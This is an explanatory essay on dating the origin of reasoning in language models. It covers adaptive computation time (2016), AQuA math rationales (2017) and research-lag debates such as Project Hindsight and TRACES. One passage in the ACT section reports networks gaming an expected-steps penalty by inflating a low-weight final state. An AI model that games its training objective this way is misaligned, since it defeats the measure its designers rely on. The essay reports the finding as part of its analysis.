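# Dating the origin of reasoning in language models, from adaptive computation (2016) to chain-of-thought prompting (2022)

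## What is being dated and how a lag is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained on its own intermediate steps to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed a few months later with DeepSeek-R1, which it published openly with a technical report. Both companies built on earlier work, and writers date the origin of the idea as early as 2016 and as late as 2022. They disagree partly about the history, but probably more about what counts as "the idea".

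### One token at a time

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. A token is usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a very large body of general text and produces a base model. The network is a stack of layers, each of which has many numerical weights, or parameters, and works on the output of the layer below. A forward pass is one run from the bottom of the stack to the top, and it produces one token. To write a whole sentence, the model adds each new token to the text so far and runs another forward pass.

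A forward pass takes about the same amount of computation however hard the question is. In the essay *Why We Think* (2025), the AI researcher Lilian Weng gives the usual rule of thumb of roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. One is a multiplication and the other an addition, according to *Is a compute crunch coming*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. So a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 200 billion operations per token, whether it is completing the phrase "the capital of France is" or answering an olympiad problem. This estimate needs two small corrections. Some models use only part of their weights for any given token, and only those weights count. Attention, the mechanism that lets the network draw on earlier text, also adds operations for every token of context, so a pass late in a long document takes more computation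 than an early one.

The main limit may be the number of sequential steps rather than the total amount of computation. Each layer works only with what the layers below have produced, so the number of layers caps how many steps can follow from one another within a pass. In Weng's example, 12345 times 56789, a person with pencil and paper writes down five partial products (567,890,000, then 113,578,000, 17,036,700, 2,271,560 and 283,945) and adds them up to 701,060,205. A model that answers straight away has to begin with the 7. But the running total still begins with a 6 after the first three products and passes 700 million only with the fourth, so to get the first digit right, the network has to do most of the sum before it writes anything.

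Writing down the partial products gets around this. Every token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a result from the top of the stack goes back in at the bottom, and the same layers can work on it again. These written intermediate steps are the chain of thought. A chain of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, or 100 trillion operations for the model with 100 billion parameters, before the answer begins. The chain can also be short for an easy question and long for a hard one. Computation used for answering, as opposed to training, is called test-time compute.

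### Weng's list

Weng published the essay on 1 May 2025 in *Welcome to Lil'Log*, a blog of learning notes, and opened it by crediting five works with large gains in what models can do. Weng lists three under test-time compute: Alex Graves (2016) built networks that learn how long to compute, Ling and colleagues (2017) collected math problems with written-out solutions, and Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained a second model to judge solutions. The other two are under chain of thought: Nye and colleagues (2021) gave models a scratchpad for intermediate results, and Wei and colleagues (2022) got a model to produce such steps by prompting alone and introduced the name "chain of thought".

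These are the candidate start dates, although Weng was reviewing methods and did not pick an origin. The sorting is also looser than it looks. The first sentence of *Why We Think* lists Ling under test-time compute, but Weng later describes Ling's paper as exploring the strategy of generating intermediate steps before a short answer, which Cobbe, Nye and Wei then continued. That later account leaves out Graves. The opening list also leaves out Zelikman and colleagues (2022), whom Weng later includes among the researchers who trained models on problems with automatically checkable answers. o1-preview and R1 made that approach famous, so the opening list may omit the work closest to current methods.

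The list is also an insider's account. Weng thanks John Schulman, a co-author of the Cobbe paper, for feedback and direct edits. This is no reason to distrust the list, since people who were there often know best what mattered, but it does mean the list needs checking against other sources.

### Five parts of trained reasoning

Weng borrows a formula from statistics that helps to say what a reasoning model adds to a language model. Let x be a problem, y the right answer and z a chain of thought. Then

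P(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The chance of a right answer is the sum, over every chain the model might write, of the chance that it writes that chain times the chance that the chain ends in the right answer. Suppose a model writes a sound chain 20 percent of the time, a sound chain leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, and an unsound one leads to it by luck 5 percent of the time. The model then scores 22 percent (0.18 plus 0.04). If training makes it write sound chains 80 percent of the time and changes nothing else, it scores 73 percent. Training a model to reason mostly shifts p(z | x) toward chains that lead to right answers.

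It has five parts, which can occur separately and historically did:

1. Variable computation per question: the model can spend more on a hard problem than on an easy one.
2. Steps in words before the answer, so that z is text which the model writes and then reads back.
3. A signal from checkable answers, such as a match with a known result or a program that passes its tests.
4. A general pretrained model as the starting point, rather than a network built for one task.
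5. Training on the model's own steps, so that chains which the model itself wrote change how it writes the next ones.

These are easy to confuse. A network can vary how long it computes without writing any steps in words. A model trained on solutions that people wrote learns to produce steps, but it learns them from those solutions rather than from its own. When a second model scores finished solutions and picks the best, checkable answers have been used to train that second model, and the model that writes the solutions may have learned nothing from them. Weng notes a borderline case in which researchers let a model write many solutions and train on the ones that reach the right answer. Weng counts this as a rudimentary form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

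DeepSeek-R1 contains all five parts, which makes it a convenient standard for comparison. DeepSeek started from a general base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used fixed rules to reward it on reasoning problems. In an experiment that used reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, the model began to write longer chains of reasoning and go back over its own mistakes as training progressed. Counting parts is still a crude measure, because a work with four of the five may lack the one that matters most for reasoning.

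Resemblance is also weak evidence of an origin, because two groups can have the same idea independently, and a paper that contained every part but that nobody read could not have influenced later work. So each candidate has to pass a second test, documented descent: the people who built the later systems must have cited it, reused its data or come from the same group of authors. These three kinds of evidence differ in strength. For example, Xie and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 on both Ling's problems and Cobbe's, which establishes that they had the data but is much weaker evidence of where they got their method. A credit in a review such as Weng's is weaker still, because a reviewer in 2025 is looking for precursors and will find some. DeepSeek's technical report at least has a list of references to check, but for o1-preview Weng can cite only an announcement.

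### The lag

The lag is the deployment date, when the idea is in real use, minus the start date. If ideas in AI usually take many years to get from a first paper to a working product, the ideas behind the systems of the next few years are probably already in print, and a forecaster could look for them. If the lag is short, an idea that nobody has had yet could still come into use within the forecast period.

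The hard part of measuring the lag is choosing a start date. With deployment fixed at September 2024, the lag is more than eight years if counted from 2016 and less than three if counted from 2022. People who study other technologies have argued about this choice since the 1960s, and in two cases it largely determined the result.

### Does basic research pay? Two verdicts

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, is the final report on the US Department of Defense's attempt in the 1960s to find out what it was getting for its research money. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft, and identified what was new in each compared with its predecessor. They traced every novelty back to "events",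 each defined as a new idea together with the work that first tested it, and documented 710 of them. Each team had about three months per system, and the project concentrated on work done after 1945, which limited it to roughly 20 years. The Office estimated that the project found between a third and a half of the events that a more thorough search would have found.

The teams found very little evidence that recent undirected basic research, done to extend knowledge and not to solve an assigned problem, had contributed to better weapons. An early version of the report called its contribution "very small". According to Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore's history of the project in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the Defense Department rewrote the passage after the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, and the White House's science office expressed concern. The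 new version stressed that post-1945 science had contributed most when it was "oriented".

According to the preface to the final report, basic research aimed at an assigned problem reached systems about nine years after its conception, but some undirected basic research took 20 years or more. A study that looks back about 20 years will miss much of this slower research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering recognized the problem. It warned readers not to use the findings to judge the value of fundamental science, and noted that people who didn't know wave mechanics would have been unlikely to invent the transistor.

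The National Science Foundation replied quickly with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a study carried out by the Illinois Institute of Technology's research arm. It traced five innovations to their scientific origins: magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). Pirtle and Moore point out that some of the events go back to the 1850s, although people often describe the study's window as about 50 years. About 70 percent of the events were "nonmission" research, meaning work that sought knowledge with no particular application in view, and such work peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The study concluded that all five innovations originated in nonmission research.

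The length of a lag depends on the start date, as the history of ferrites shows. TRACES starts that history with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends it with the first commercial use, in the computers of the early 1950s, which gives a lag of well over 50 years. But the events cluster in the 1930s, when several kinds of ferrite appeared, and starting there would give a lag of about 20 years.

The window cannot explain the whole disagreement between the two studies, based on a rough estimate from the TRACES figures. Pirtle and Moore report that 30 percent of an innovation's nonmission events had happened by 30 years before it, 70 percent by 20 years and 85 percent by 10 years. For research with a specific application in mind, the figures were 22, 38 and 62 percent. Of every 100 events, 70 are nonmission, and a 20-year window would keep 30 percent of those, or 21. Of the other 30 events, it would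 keep at least 62 percent, about 19, if development work came no earlier than applied research, and at most all 30. The nonmission share would therefore fall from 70 percent to somewhere between 41 and 53 percent. That is a big drop, but the remaining share is still nowhere near "very small".

Other differences must account for the rest. Hindsight studied upgrades of existing military systems, which probably needed less new science than the new civilian inventions TRACES studied. Each TRACES team also classified events at its own discretion. Both agencies got the answer that suited their budgets, which is a reason for caution about both results, though it doesn't make either wrong.

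Pirtle and Moore think that a 50-year window would probably have changed Hindsight's verdict for several of the weapons. They still defend the 20-year window because in many of Hindsight's timelines the events already become sparse more than five years before a system's development. I'm inclined not to rely on that argument, because teams with three months each, working from people's old files and memories, would find recent events more easily than distant ones.

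Hindsight's findings also make it hard to assign a single start date. Most of the systems drew on 100 to 150 contributions from after 1945, and for the Minuteman II missile, about 60 percent of the documented events came after its development had begun.

### Seventeen years

Policy papers often state that medical research takes 17 years, on average, to reach clinical practice. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) recorded the start and end points that each of 23 papers had used to quantify such delays.

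Three sources reported a lag of 17 years, but each measured something different. The first measured the time from original research to use in practice by adding up estimates from earlier studies of single stages. One of those estimates was a range of 6 to 13 years, and when Morris and colleagues allowed for this, the total became 17 to 23 years. The second source traced the papers behind five advances in newborn care back through four generations of citations. The citations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, 21 for intravenous feeding and 17 for the other three. This measured the time between papers, not when treatments reached patients. The third source, on the drug industry, gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting from discovery to market, with an average of 12.

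The agreement may be an accident. Morris and colleagues suggest that it could arise because citation indexes, records and memories only go back so far, which limits how long a lag anyone can measure and pushes the averages closer together.

Their collection includes several studies of drugs which stop the clock at about the same place, on approval or sale, and start it at different ones:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
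|---|---|---|
| Enabling scientific research | Market | 28 on average (11 to 67) |
| Drug discovery | Commercialization | 12 on average (10 to 17) |
| Chemical synthesis | US approval | 11.5 |
| Clinical testing | US marketing approval | 7.5 and 8.2 (two studies) |

The samples and periods differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the difference is in the expected direction. The candidate starting points for reasoning models vary in much the same way. Two people may each calculate a lag correctly and get different answers, because one starts from Graves's 2016 paper, which is something like enabling research, and the other from the first language models to train on their own solutions, which is closer to clinical testing.

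The end point of a lag is no more certain than its start. Only one of the studies measured the lag through to implementation in practice; many stopped at a publication or a guideline. Doctors do not always wait for guidelines. For 25 years they gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive, with no evidence that it worked. A deployment date for an AI method can be wrong in the same way if a company uses the method internally well before it announces a product.

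These choices affect estimates of the financial return on research. A British estimate put the part of the return on heart disease research that came from better health at 9 percent a year, assuming a lag of 17 years. With a lag of 10 years it was 13 percent, and with 25 years it was 6 percent.

Morris and colleagues wanted researchers to agree on definitions, stages and measures before computing more averages, and to report the spread as well as the mean. In one study, the middle half of the lags between a treatment's first description and its first specific use ranged from 0 to 221 years. Their advice spread less widely than the 17-year average. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, published in June 2020, asks whether a vaccine might take 17 months instead, and describes the 17-year average as having gained considerable traction since their review.

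## 2016: networks that learn how long to compute

The earliest work on Weng's list came out more than a year before the transformer, the network design that nearly all of today's language models use. Graves (2016) begins *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* by noting that a problem can be short to state but take very long to solve. Fermat fitted a conjecture into a margin, and mathematicians needed three and a half centuries to prove it. Most machine-learning systems did not account for this, because an experimenter fixed the amount of computation in advance. Graves, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wanted a network to learn from data how much computation each input needed.

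### The halting unit

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers holding whatever the network has retained from earlier items, and normally it updates the state once per item. If x_t is the item at position t, s_t the state and y_t the output, then

s_t = S(s_{t−1}, x_t)

y_t = W · s_t + b

where S is the update function and W and b are learned weights.

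Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) lets a network perform several updates on the same item before moving to the next one. Each update n produces an intermediate state s_n and an intermediate output y_n. All the updates use the same weights, so extra updates add computation but no parameters. Graves also added a flag to the input that marks the first update on each item, so the network can distinguish a repeated item from another update on the same one.

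The new component is the halting unit. It turns each intermediate state into a number between 0 and 1:

h_n = σ(W_h · s_n + b_h)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range. The network adds up these halting values as it goes and stops at the first step where the total reaches 1 − ε:

N(t) = the smallest n for which h_1 + … + h_n ≥ 1 − ε

Graves set ε to 0.01. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so without this small allowance every item would need at least two steps.

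The halting values also serve as weights. Each step before the last has a halting probability p_n equal to its halting value h_n, and the last step gets the remainder, whatever is left over from 1:

R(t) = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_{N(t)−1})

The state that the network carries forward, and the output it gives, are averages over all the steps with these probabilities as weights:

s_t = Σ_n p_n · s_n and y_t = Σ_n p_n · y_n

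Suppose the halting values are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. The running totals are 0.4, 0.75 and 1.05, and the third is the first to reach 0.99, so N(t) is 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the three steps get weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. If the intermediate outputs were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the network would output their weighted sum, 0.515.

This result is odd, because the last step has had the most computation but gets the least weight here. Graves chose averaging over a more obvious design, which would treat the halting values as probabilities, draw a random number at each step, and use only the state at which the network stopped. He rejected that design because each decision to stop or continue affects all the later ones, so randomness accumulates over a long sequence and makes the training signal noisy. Averaging involves no randomness, so ordinary gradient descent works, because the training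 program can calculate how a small change to each network parameter would affect the error. Averaging does assume that a blend of two states means something in between the two. Graves expected this assumption to matter less as training went on, because the averaging weight tends to concentrate on a single step.

### Paying for steps

Left alone, such a network will tend to use as many steps as it can, since more steps help it avoid errors. Graves therefore added a charge. The ponder cost of one item is N(t) + R(t), the cost P of a sequence is the sum over its items, and training minimizes

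L + τ · P

where L is the ordinary prediction error and τ, the time penalty, sets the price of computation. The ponder cost in the example is 3 + 0.25 = 3.25. With τ at 0.01 it adds 0.0325 to the quantity that training tries to reduce.

The ponder cost adds the remainder to the number of steps, N(t), because gradient descent needs a quantity that responds to small changes in the network's parameters. The remainder does, but N(t) is a whole number and usually stays the same. If the first halting value rises from 0.4 to 0.41, one hundredth of the total weight moves from the third step to the first, and the ponder cost falls by 0.01. Training favors that change unless the first step's answer is enough worse than the third's to outweigh the lower ponder cost. Many such changes raise the early values until their total reaches 0.99 and the network no longer runs the third step.

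At that moment the ponder cost jumps. With halting values of 0.5 and 0.489, the network takes a third step and the cost is 3.011; with 0.5 and 0.49, it stops after two and the cost is 2.5. Graves ignored these jumps and treated N(t) as constant when calculating gradients. An earlier version of the paper wrongly described the cost as smooth, and Graves thanks five people for catching the error, including Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, called the method an "ad-hoc relaxation" of a tidier model in which the network chooses one definite number of steps. Their version only matched ACT's trade-off between speed and accuracy on images, so Graves's shortcut seems to have done little practical harm.

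Penalizing the *expected* number of steps worked less well, although it sounds more natural. Networks that Graves trained this way set the first halting value just under the threshold and the following ones to zero, which kept the expected number of steps small while they continued computing. The last step had almost no weight in the average, but the networks made the numbers in its state so large that it dominated the result.

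Graves acknowledged that the network's behavior depends heavily on τ, which has to be set by hand, and that the paper has no good rule for choosing it.

### Parity, logic, addition and sorting

Graves compared networks with and without ACT on four artificial tasks, training 20 randomly initialized networks for each value of τ. In three of the tasks, a single input contains a problem that takes several steps to solve.

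The clearest case is parity, a task in which the network receives 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and must determine whether the count of 1s is odd. This is trivial for a recurrent network that reads the numbers one at a time, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd. When the network received all 64 together and had only a single step, it got almost 40 percent wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5 percent.

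In the logic task, each input holds two bits and a list of up to ten logic gates, such as AND and OR. The network must apply the gates in order and carry the result over to the next input. About 20% of sequences contained a mistake without ACT, and almost none did with ACT at penalties of 0.01 or less. In the addition task, the network keeps a running total of numbers with up to five digits. Networks with ACT solved this task at every penalty Graves tried.

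ACT gave a smaller gain on sorting. The network reads between 2 and 15 numbers one at a time, so the input already comes in steps, and then lists their positions in order from the smallest number to the largest. ACT cut the error rate from around 12 percent to around 6 percent at the best penalty, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation.

Besides a lower error rate, Graves wanted harder inputs to get more steps, and the results on this were mixed. In the better parity networks, the ponder time (the number of steps per input) grew roughly in line with the number of bits that mattered. The most efficient addition networks took about one step per digit, which is what a person doing long addition would need. But on the logic task, the easiest inputs got surprisingly many steps, with some networks taking more than ten to work out a single gate, and ponder time rose with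 difficulty only from five gates upward. Graves guessed that the networks had learned to treat up to five gates as one combined operation and needed a different, step-by-step procedure beyond that. This remains a guess because nobody can read the intermediate states, which are lists of numbers.

### Text

In the fifth task, the closest to a language model's, networks with 1,500 memory cells read raw Wikipedia text, markup included, and predicted each next character. This time ACT made little difference to the error, whatever the time penalty, although the networks with ACT may have learned from slightly less data. They also took far fewer steps per input than on the other tasks.

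The network regularly took extra steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. Graves suggested that it was using the time to predict the next word or clause, and pointed to experiments in which human readers slow down at similar places. The network did not take extra steps on the ID numbers in the markup, even though it predicted them very badly. More computation can't help predict random digits, so the network was adding steps where they could help, which is better than adding them wherever the error is high.

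This experiment probably understates the method's benefit somewhat. Most characters in running text are easy to predict from the few before them, so an average over all characters will hide a gain at the rare places where a calculation would help. Training also took many days, so Graves left out the lowest time penalties, under which a network computes longest.

ACT's results on language improved later that year. Graves gave a talk in Barcelona on 10 December, according to the program of NAMPI's *Neural Abstract Machines & Program Induction Workshop* (2016). The slides, *Learning When to Halt With Adaptive Computation Time*, by Graves, Vinyals and colleagues, include results for a language model that predicts whole words. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among (lower is better), was 44 without ACT and 39 with ACT and a limit of ten steps per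 word. In translation from English to French, ACT raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 37.5 to 38.3.

These gains are real but modest. But the slides also give a score of 39 for a language model that took exactly five steps on every word. The version with learned halting got the same score with an average of 4.3 steps, so learning when to stop saved about 14 percent of the steps without improving the predictions.

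### Would a fixed number do?

ACT lets a network take more than one step per input and makes the number of steps depend on the input. Only the second change bears on whether the network learned how long to compute. Graves mainly compared ACT with networks that took a single step, and those comparisons can't separate the effect of varying the number of steps from the effect of having more of them.

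Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016), in *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, offered some early evidence for learned halting. They applied it to judging whether the second of two English sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one of their examples, an elderly man uses an umbrella in a thunderstorm, and then an old man shelters with a *closed* umbrella. The network with learned halting got 82.7 percent of the test pairs right, taking five steps on average. Networks fixed at two, four and eight steps got 76.2, 81.7 and 81.0 percent.

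The comparison favors learned halting, though, because Neumann and colleagues took the setup that worked best with it and cut it off after a fixed number of steps. The fixed versions therefore lost both the learned stopping point and the averaging that went with it. A simpler model with no repeated steps, which they built for reference, scored 83.8 percent, higher than any of these.

Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran the fairer test. They trained networks from the start to take the same number of steps on every input, with no halting unit, no ponder cost and no averaging; the network just passes on its last state. They then compared these with ACT on Graves's parity and addition tasks, and counted a task as solved at 98 percent accuracy. These are some of the settings that worked:

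| Task | Method | Average steps per input | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Learned halting, τ = 0.01 | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity | Learned halting, τ = 0.001 | 2.04 | 55,000 |
| Parity | Fixed at 2 | 2 | 22,000 |
| Addition | Learned halting, τ = 0.01 | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition | Fixed at 3 | 3 | 997,000 |
| Addition | Fixed at 5 | 5 | 514,000 |

Fixed repeats solved both tasks, and the best fixed setting needed much less training than the best ACT setting. Fojo and colleagues write that the fixed networks also used fewer steps per input, but their figures show this only for addition. On parity, ACT used slightly fewer, 1.81 against 2. The training figures also look noisy. On parity, ACT with a penalty of 0.005 took 356,000 training steps, about seven times as many as with the next lower and next higher penalties.

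Experimenters also have to choose a fixed number of repeats for each task, much as Graves had to choose τ. Two steps were enough for parity but too few for addition, and networks with too many repeats became unstable. Fojo and colleagues argue that the number of repeats is at least easier to understand than τ.

So most of the improvement on these two tasks came from having several steps, and little or none from learning how many. But these tasks are a limited test of learned halting. If two steps are enough for any parity problem of up to 64 bits, the hardest input needs hardly more computation than the easiest, and an adaptive network can save almost none. Learned halting should help when one question needs three steps and the next needs three thousand. People often ask modern reasoning models questions that differ this much, and a fixed chain of thousands of tokens would be absurd for most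 of them. Neither paper tested such a range, so they leave open whether variable computation is valuable, but their results weaken the claim that Graves's experiments had already demonstrated its value in 2016.

### Halt neurons before 2016

Graves names as a predecessor *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2012), which describes recurrent networks with a special halt neuron that ends the computation when its activation passes a threshold. The name comes from the theory of computation, where a self-delimiting program determines its own length as it runs, without an external end marker. Each use of a connection between two neurons adds to the running time, and the learning procedure favors networks that solve their task in less time. Schmidhuber concludes that such networks can in principle learn to select their own running time, which is very nearly what Graves aimed for four years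 later.

The two differ mainly in how the network learns. Graves's halting values change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust them together with everything else. A halt neuron either fires or doesn't, and Schmidhuber proposed to find good weights by searching through possible programs in rounds. Round i tries every program whose running time is at most 2^i times the probability assigned to that program beforehand. A program with a probability of 1/8 that runs for 4 units of time is first tried in round 5, when its limit is 32/8 = 4 units. The search therefore tries short, probable programs first, but it becomes very slow when the network has many weights to set.

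Schmidhuber's paper contains no experiments, but *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports some, using a network that moved a small window around a photograph of Lugano. PowerPlay is a procedure that invents its own tasks. The current network must fail each new task, and the modified network must solve it without losing any earlier skill. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, a network with 80 main neurons learned 67 action sequences, which ran for up to 27 steps before the halt neuron fired. It was trained by randomly changing a few weights at a time. The network did learn to carry out old tasks with less computation, but because the procedure invented all the tasks itself, the result can't be compared with other methods on an outside problem. Graves's parity result is much stronger evidence that a halting mechanism is useful.

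There is good evidence that the 2016 work descends from the 2012 work. Graves cites both papers and had earlier written papers with Schmidhuber on handwriting recognition. Anyone who dates the idea by its aim, a network that controls its own running time, therefore has little reason to stop at 2016. Dating it to 2012 makes the lag to o1-preview 12 years instead of eight. But 2012 is not a natural stopping place either, because Schmidhuber remarks that some types of self-delimiting network had existed for decades and gives an example from 1989. The underlying theory of self-delimiting programs goes back to the 1970s. Traced back far enough, the idea becomes so general that it covers every computer program with a stop instruction.

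One can defend 2016 as the date of the first halting rule that a network could learn by gradient descent, along with its other weights. This fairly describes what was new in ACT, but the rule's connection to reasoning models is less clear. They have no halting unit, and stop thinking by writing a token the same way they write every other token.

### How much of a reasoning model was there in 2016?

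ACT clearly has the first of the five parts of trained reasoning, variable computation. It clearly lacks two others, intermediate steps in words and general pretraining on text, which came later. Every network in Graves's paper started from random weights and learned one task, so a network that could compute parity could not add.

The remaining two parts are harder to score. In Graves's experiments the training signal came from known right answers, and for the artificial tasks a program could generate and check as many of these as needed. The network had to develop its own intermediate steps, guided only by the final answer and the ponder cost. This resembles DeepSeek's training of R1 more than imitating written solutions does. ACT therefore has three of the five parts on a generous count, but only one on a strict count, because there was no reward and the network never produced a step that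 anyone could collect and train on.

A deeper difference is how the training signal reaches the steps. In ACT, gradients flow back through the hidden states. A model that writes its steps in words has to pick one token at a time, usually at random from a range of likely ones, and gradients can't pass through that choice. Researchers therefore train such models by letting them try many chains and reinforcing the ones that work. Graves considered a random version of halting but rejected it, citing the noise that researchers had seen in policy gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning. The slides from December list ACT as more important for supervised learning, in which the right outputs are given, than for reinforcement learning. The later breakthrough used reinforcement learning, which Graves had avoided, probably for good reasons at the time, since a network with random initial weights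 would hardly ever have found a useful chain of steps to reinforce.

The best evidence that scratchpads derive from Graves's work is a citation in *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced them. It cites Graves for the problem of fitting computation to difficulty and says that a scratchpad gives a transformer "adaptive computation time". Nye and colleagues borrowed the goal and the phrase, but they describe their own method as a different approach, which changes the task and leaves the network unchanged. The closest successors to Graves's mechanism were networks that, from 2018 onward, repeated their layers without writing out intermediate steps.

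## 2017: models trained to write out solutions to math problems

By 2017 several programs could solve simple word problems by turning them into equations for ordinary software to solve. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues wanted a neural network to write out the whole solution before choosing an answer. Its steps would be sentences and formulas that people could read, unlike the steps in Graves's networks.

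### The AQuA problems

A network needs many solved problems to learn to write out solutions. Ling and colleagues collected 34,202 multiple-choice questions like those on the GMAT and GRE, two admission tests for graduate study, from websites that also explained the answers. Crowdworkers then wrote 70,318 more. Each worker saw five of the collected questions, picked one and wrote a similar question with its own solution, though some workers changed little more than the numbers.

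Each problem in the collection, AQuA, comes with five answer options and a written solution, or rationale, that averages about 106 tokens. Ling and colleagues set aside 250 problems for development and 250 for testing, removed by hand near copies of these from the rest, and trained on the remaining 100,949.

### A hidden program that writes the text

The network writes a program, and running the program produces the rationale. Each instruction specifies an operation, its inputs and where the result goes, which is either the visible text or a memory for intermediate values. The inputs can come from a fixed vocabulary, the question, or anything the program has already produced.

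The programs can use 22 operations. The simplest writes a word, and most instructions in a typical program do only that. Twelve do mathematics, from addition to sines and factorials. The remaining nine convert between formats, such as decimals and fractions, or look up which of the five options matches a result.

One of the problems asks for the probability that two cards from a pack of 52 are both kings. The rationale counts the possible pairs of cards (1,326) and the possible pairs of kings (6), then divides to get 6/1326 = 1/221, which is option C. The first 14 instructions write "Let s be the sample space. Then n(s) =", one token at a time. The next eight write "52C2 = 1326", where 52C2 is the usual notation for the number of ways to choose 2 things from 52:

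| Instruction | Action | Result | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Read "52" in the question as a number | 52 | Memory |
| 16 | Write that number | 52 | Text |
| 17 to 19 | Write three tokens | C2 = | Text |
| 20 | Read the "2" just written as a number | 2 | Memory |
| 21 | Count the ways to choose 2 from 52 | 1,326 | Memory |
| 22 | Write that number | 1326 | Text |

The network only has to select the counting operation at the right point and give it the right two numbers, and the operation computes 1,326. Later the network can use the same operation for the four kings to get 6, then divide 6 by 1,326. Once it has written the result, 1/221, the lookup operation can compare that with the options and return C.

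### Finding the program

AQuA contains rationales but no programs, so the network has to find the programs itself. Training tries to maximize

p(y | x) = Σ_{z ∈ Z(y)} p(z | x)

where x is the question with its options, y is the rationale followed by the letter of the right option, z is a program, and Z(y) is the set of programs that write exactly y. Weng's formula for chains of thought has the same shape, but there z is the chain and y only the answer. Here the written solution is part of y. There are far too many programs to add up, so training works with a sample that the network generates.

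A randomly drawn program would almost never produce y, so Ling and colleagues search for programs one token of the rationale at a time. For each token, the search keeps only the instructions that can produce it directly or through a single intermediate value, not counting conversions between text and numbers.

Writing out the rationale makes the search problem much smaller. Without it, the search would have to get from the question about kings to 1/221 by finding two counts and a division in the right order, and one of the counts uses a 4 that isn't in the question. The rationale supplies the 4 as an ordinary token, and each later result is one operation away from numbers already in the text. Ling and colleagues report that their method failed to solve the task at all without the rationales.

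The search can still accept a wrong program, because an incorrect calculation can produce the right token. The 6 in "4C2 = 6" is the number of ways to choose 2 kings from 4, but it is also 4 plus 2, so both instructions pass the filter. The network can learn which one is right only from other problems where the two give different results.

### Ninety-one problems out of 250

The network chose the right option for 91 of the 250 test problems, or 36.4 percent. Three baseline networks, which wrote rationales without a hidden program, scored between 20.2 and 20.8 percent, about the same as the 20 percent expected from guessing. The margin of error is about six points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gain. But if the network guessed whenever it couldn't solve a problem, it solved only about a fifth of the problems.

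Those were mostly easy problems that take one or two operations. One was to find how many cakes someone had cut, given that each cake made 10 slices and there were 120 slices in total. The network wrote "120 / 10 = 12 cakes" and chose the right option. Ling and colleagues described generating complex rationales as an unsolved problem.

The baselines also wrote a rationale before answering, but it didn't improve their answers, which makes it hard to date reasoning in words to this experiment. The simplest of the three often wrote little more than "Answer should be D", but the two that could copy numbers from the question wrote fuller rationales and still scored at chance. The better network did better because it could do exact arithmetic. The rationales clearly helped guide the search during training, but the experiment doesn't establish that writing out steps helps a network when it answers.

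### Reasons given before the answer

Other researchers were already training networks to explain their outputs, usually after the fact. For example, a network would classify a picture and then generate a plausible explanation for the classification. Ling and colleagues distinguish their rationale from these explanations by calling it a latent variable that gives rise to the answer. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to account for observed data. Given a new question, the network has to write a rationale before it gives the option letter, so the rationale can influence the choice, unlike an explanation written afterward. Ling and colleagues conclude that their rationales represent the steps behind an answer more faithfully.

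The term is a little loose, since the rationale is visible during training and only the program is hidden. Writing the rationale first also doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it. After the rationale, the network must choose one of five letters. It may look up its computed result among the options, but it doesn't have to. Ling and colleagues don't report a direct test, such as changing a number in the rationale to see whether the letter changes too. Still, their distinction between reasons that come before an answer and reasons that come after it matters for every later candidate.

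### Two earlier claims

Two projects that Ling and colleagues cite arguably support an earlier date. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015), Reed and de Freitas trained a recurrent network on execution traces, which record every step of a correct run of a procedure. For addition, the network has a scratch pad with one row for each number, one for carries and one for the result. To add 96 and 125, it adds 6 and 5, writes 1 and marks a carry, then moves left and repeats until it has 221. At every step it outputs a probability that the current procedure is finished, and it stops when this passes 0.5. This learned stopping signal came a few months before Graves's halting unit, but the network learned when to stop from the traces.

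After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the network added numbers of up to 3,000 digits without error. A single network learned addition, sorting and turning pictures of cars to a standard view, using 21 subprograms in total. Nye and colleagues later taught language models long addition in much the same way, with the carries written out as text. However, somebody must already have the algorithm to produce the traces, and most questions that people ask have no known algorithm.

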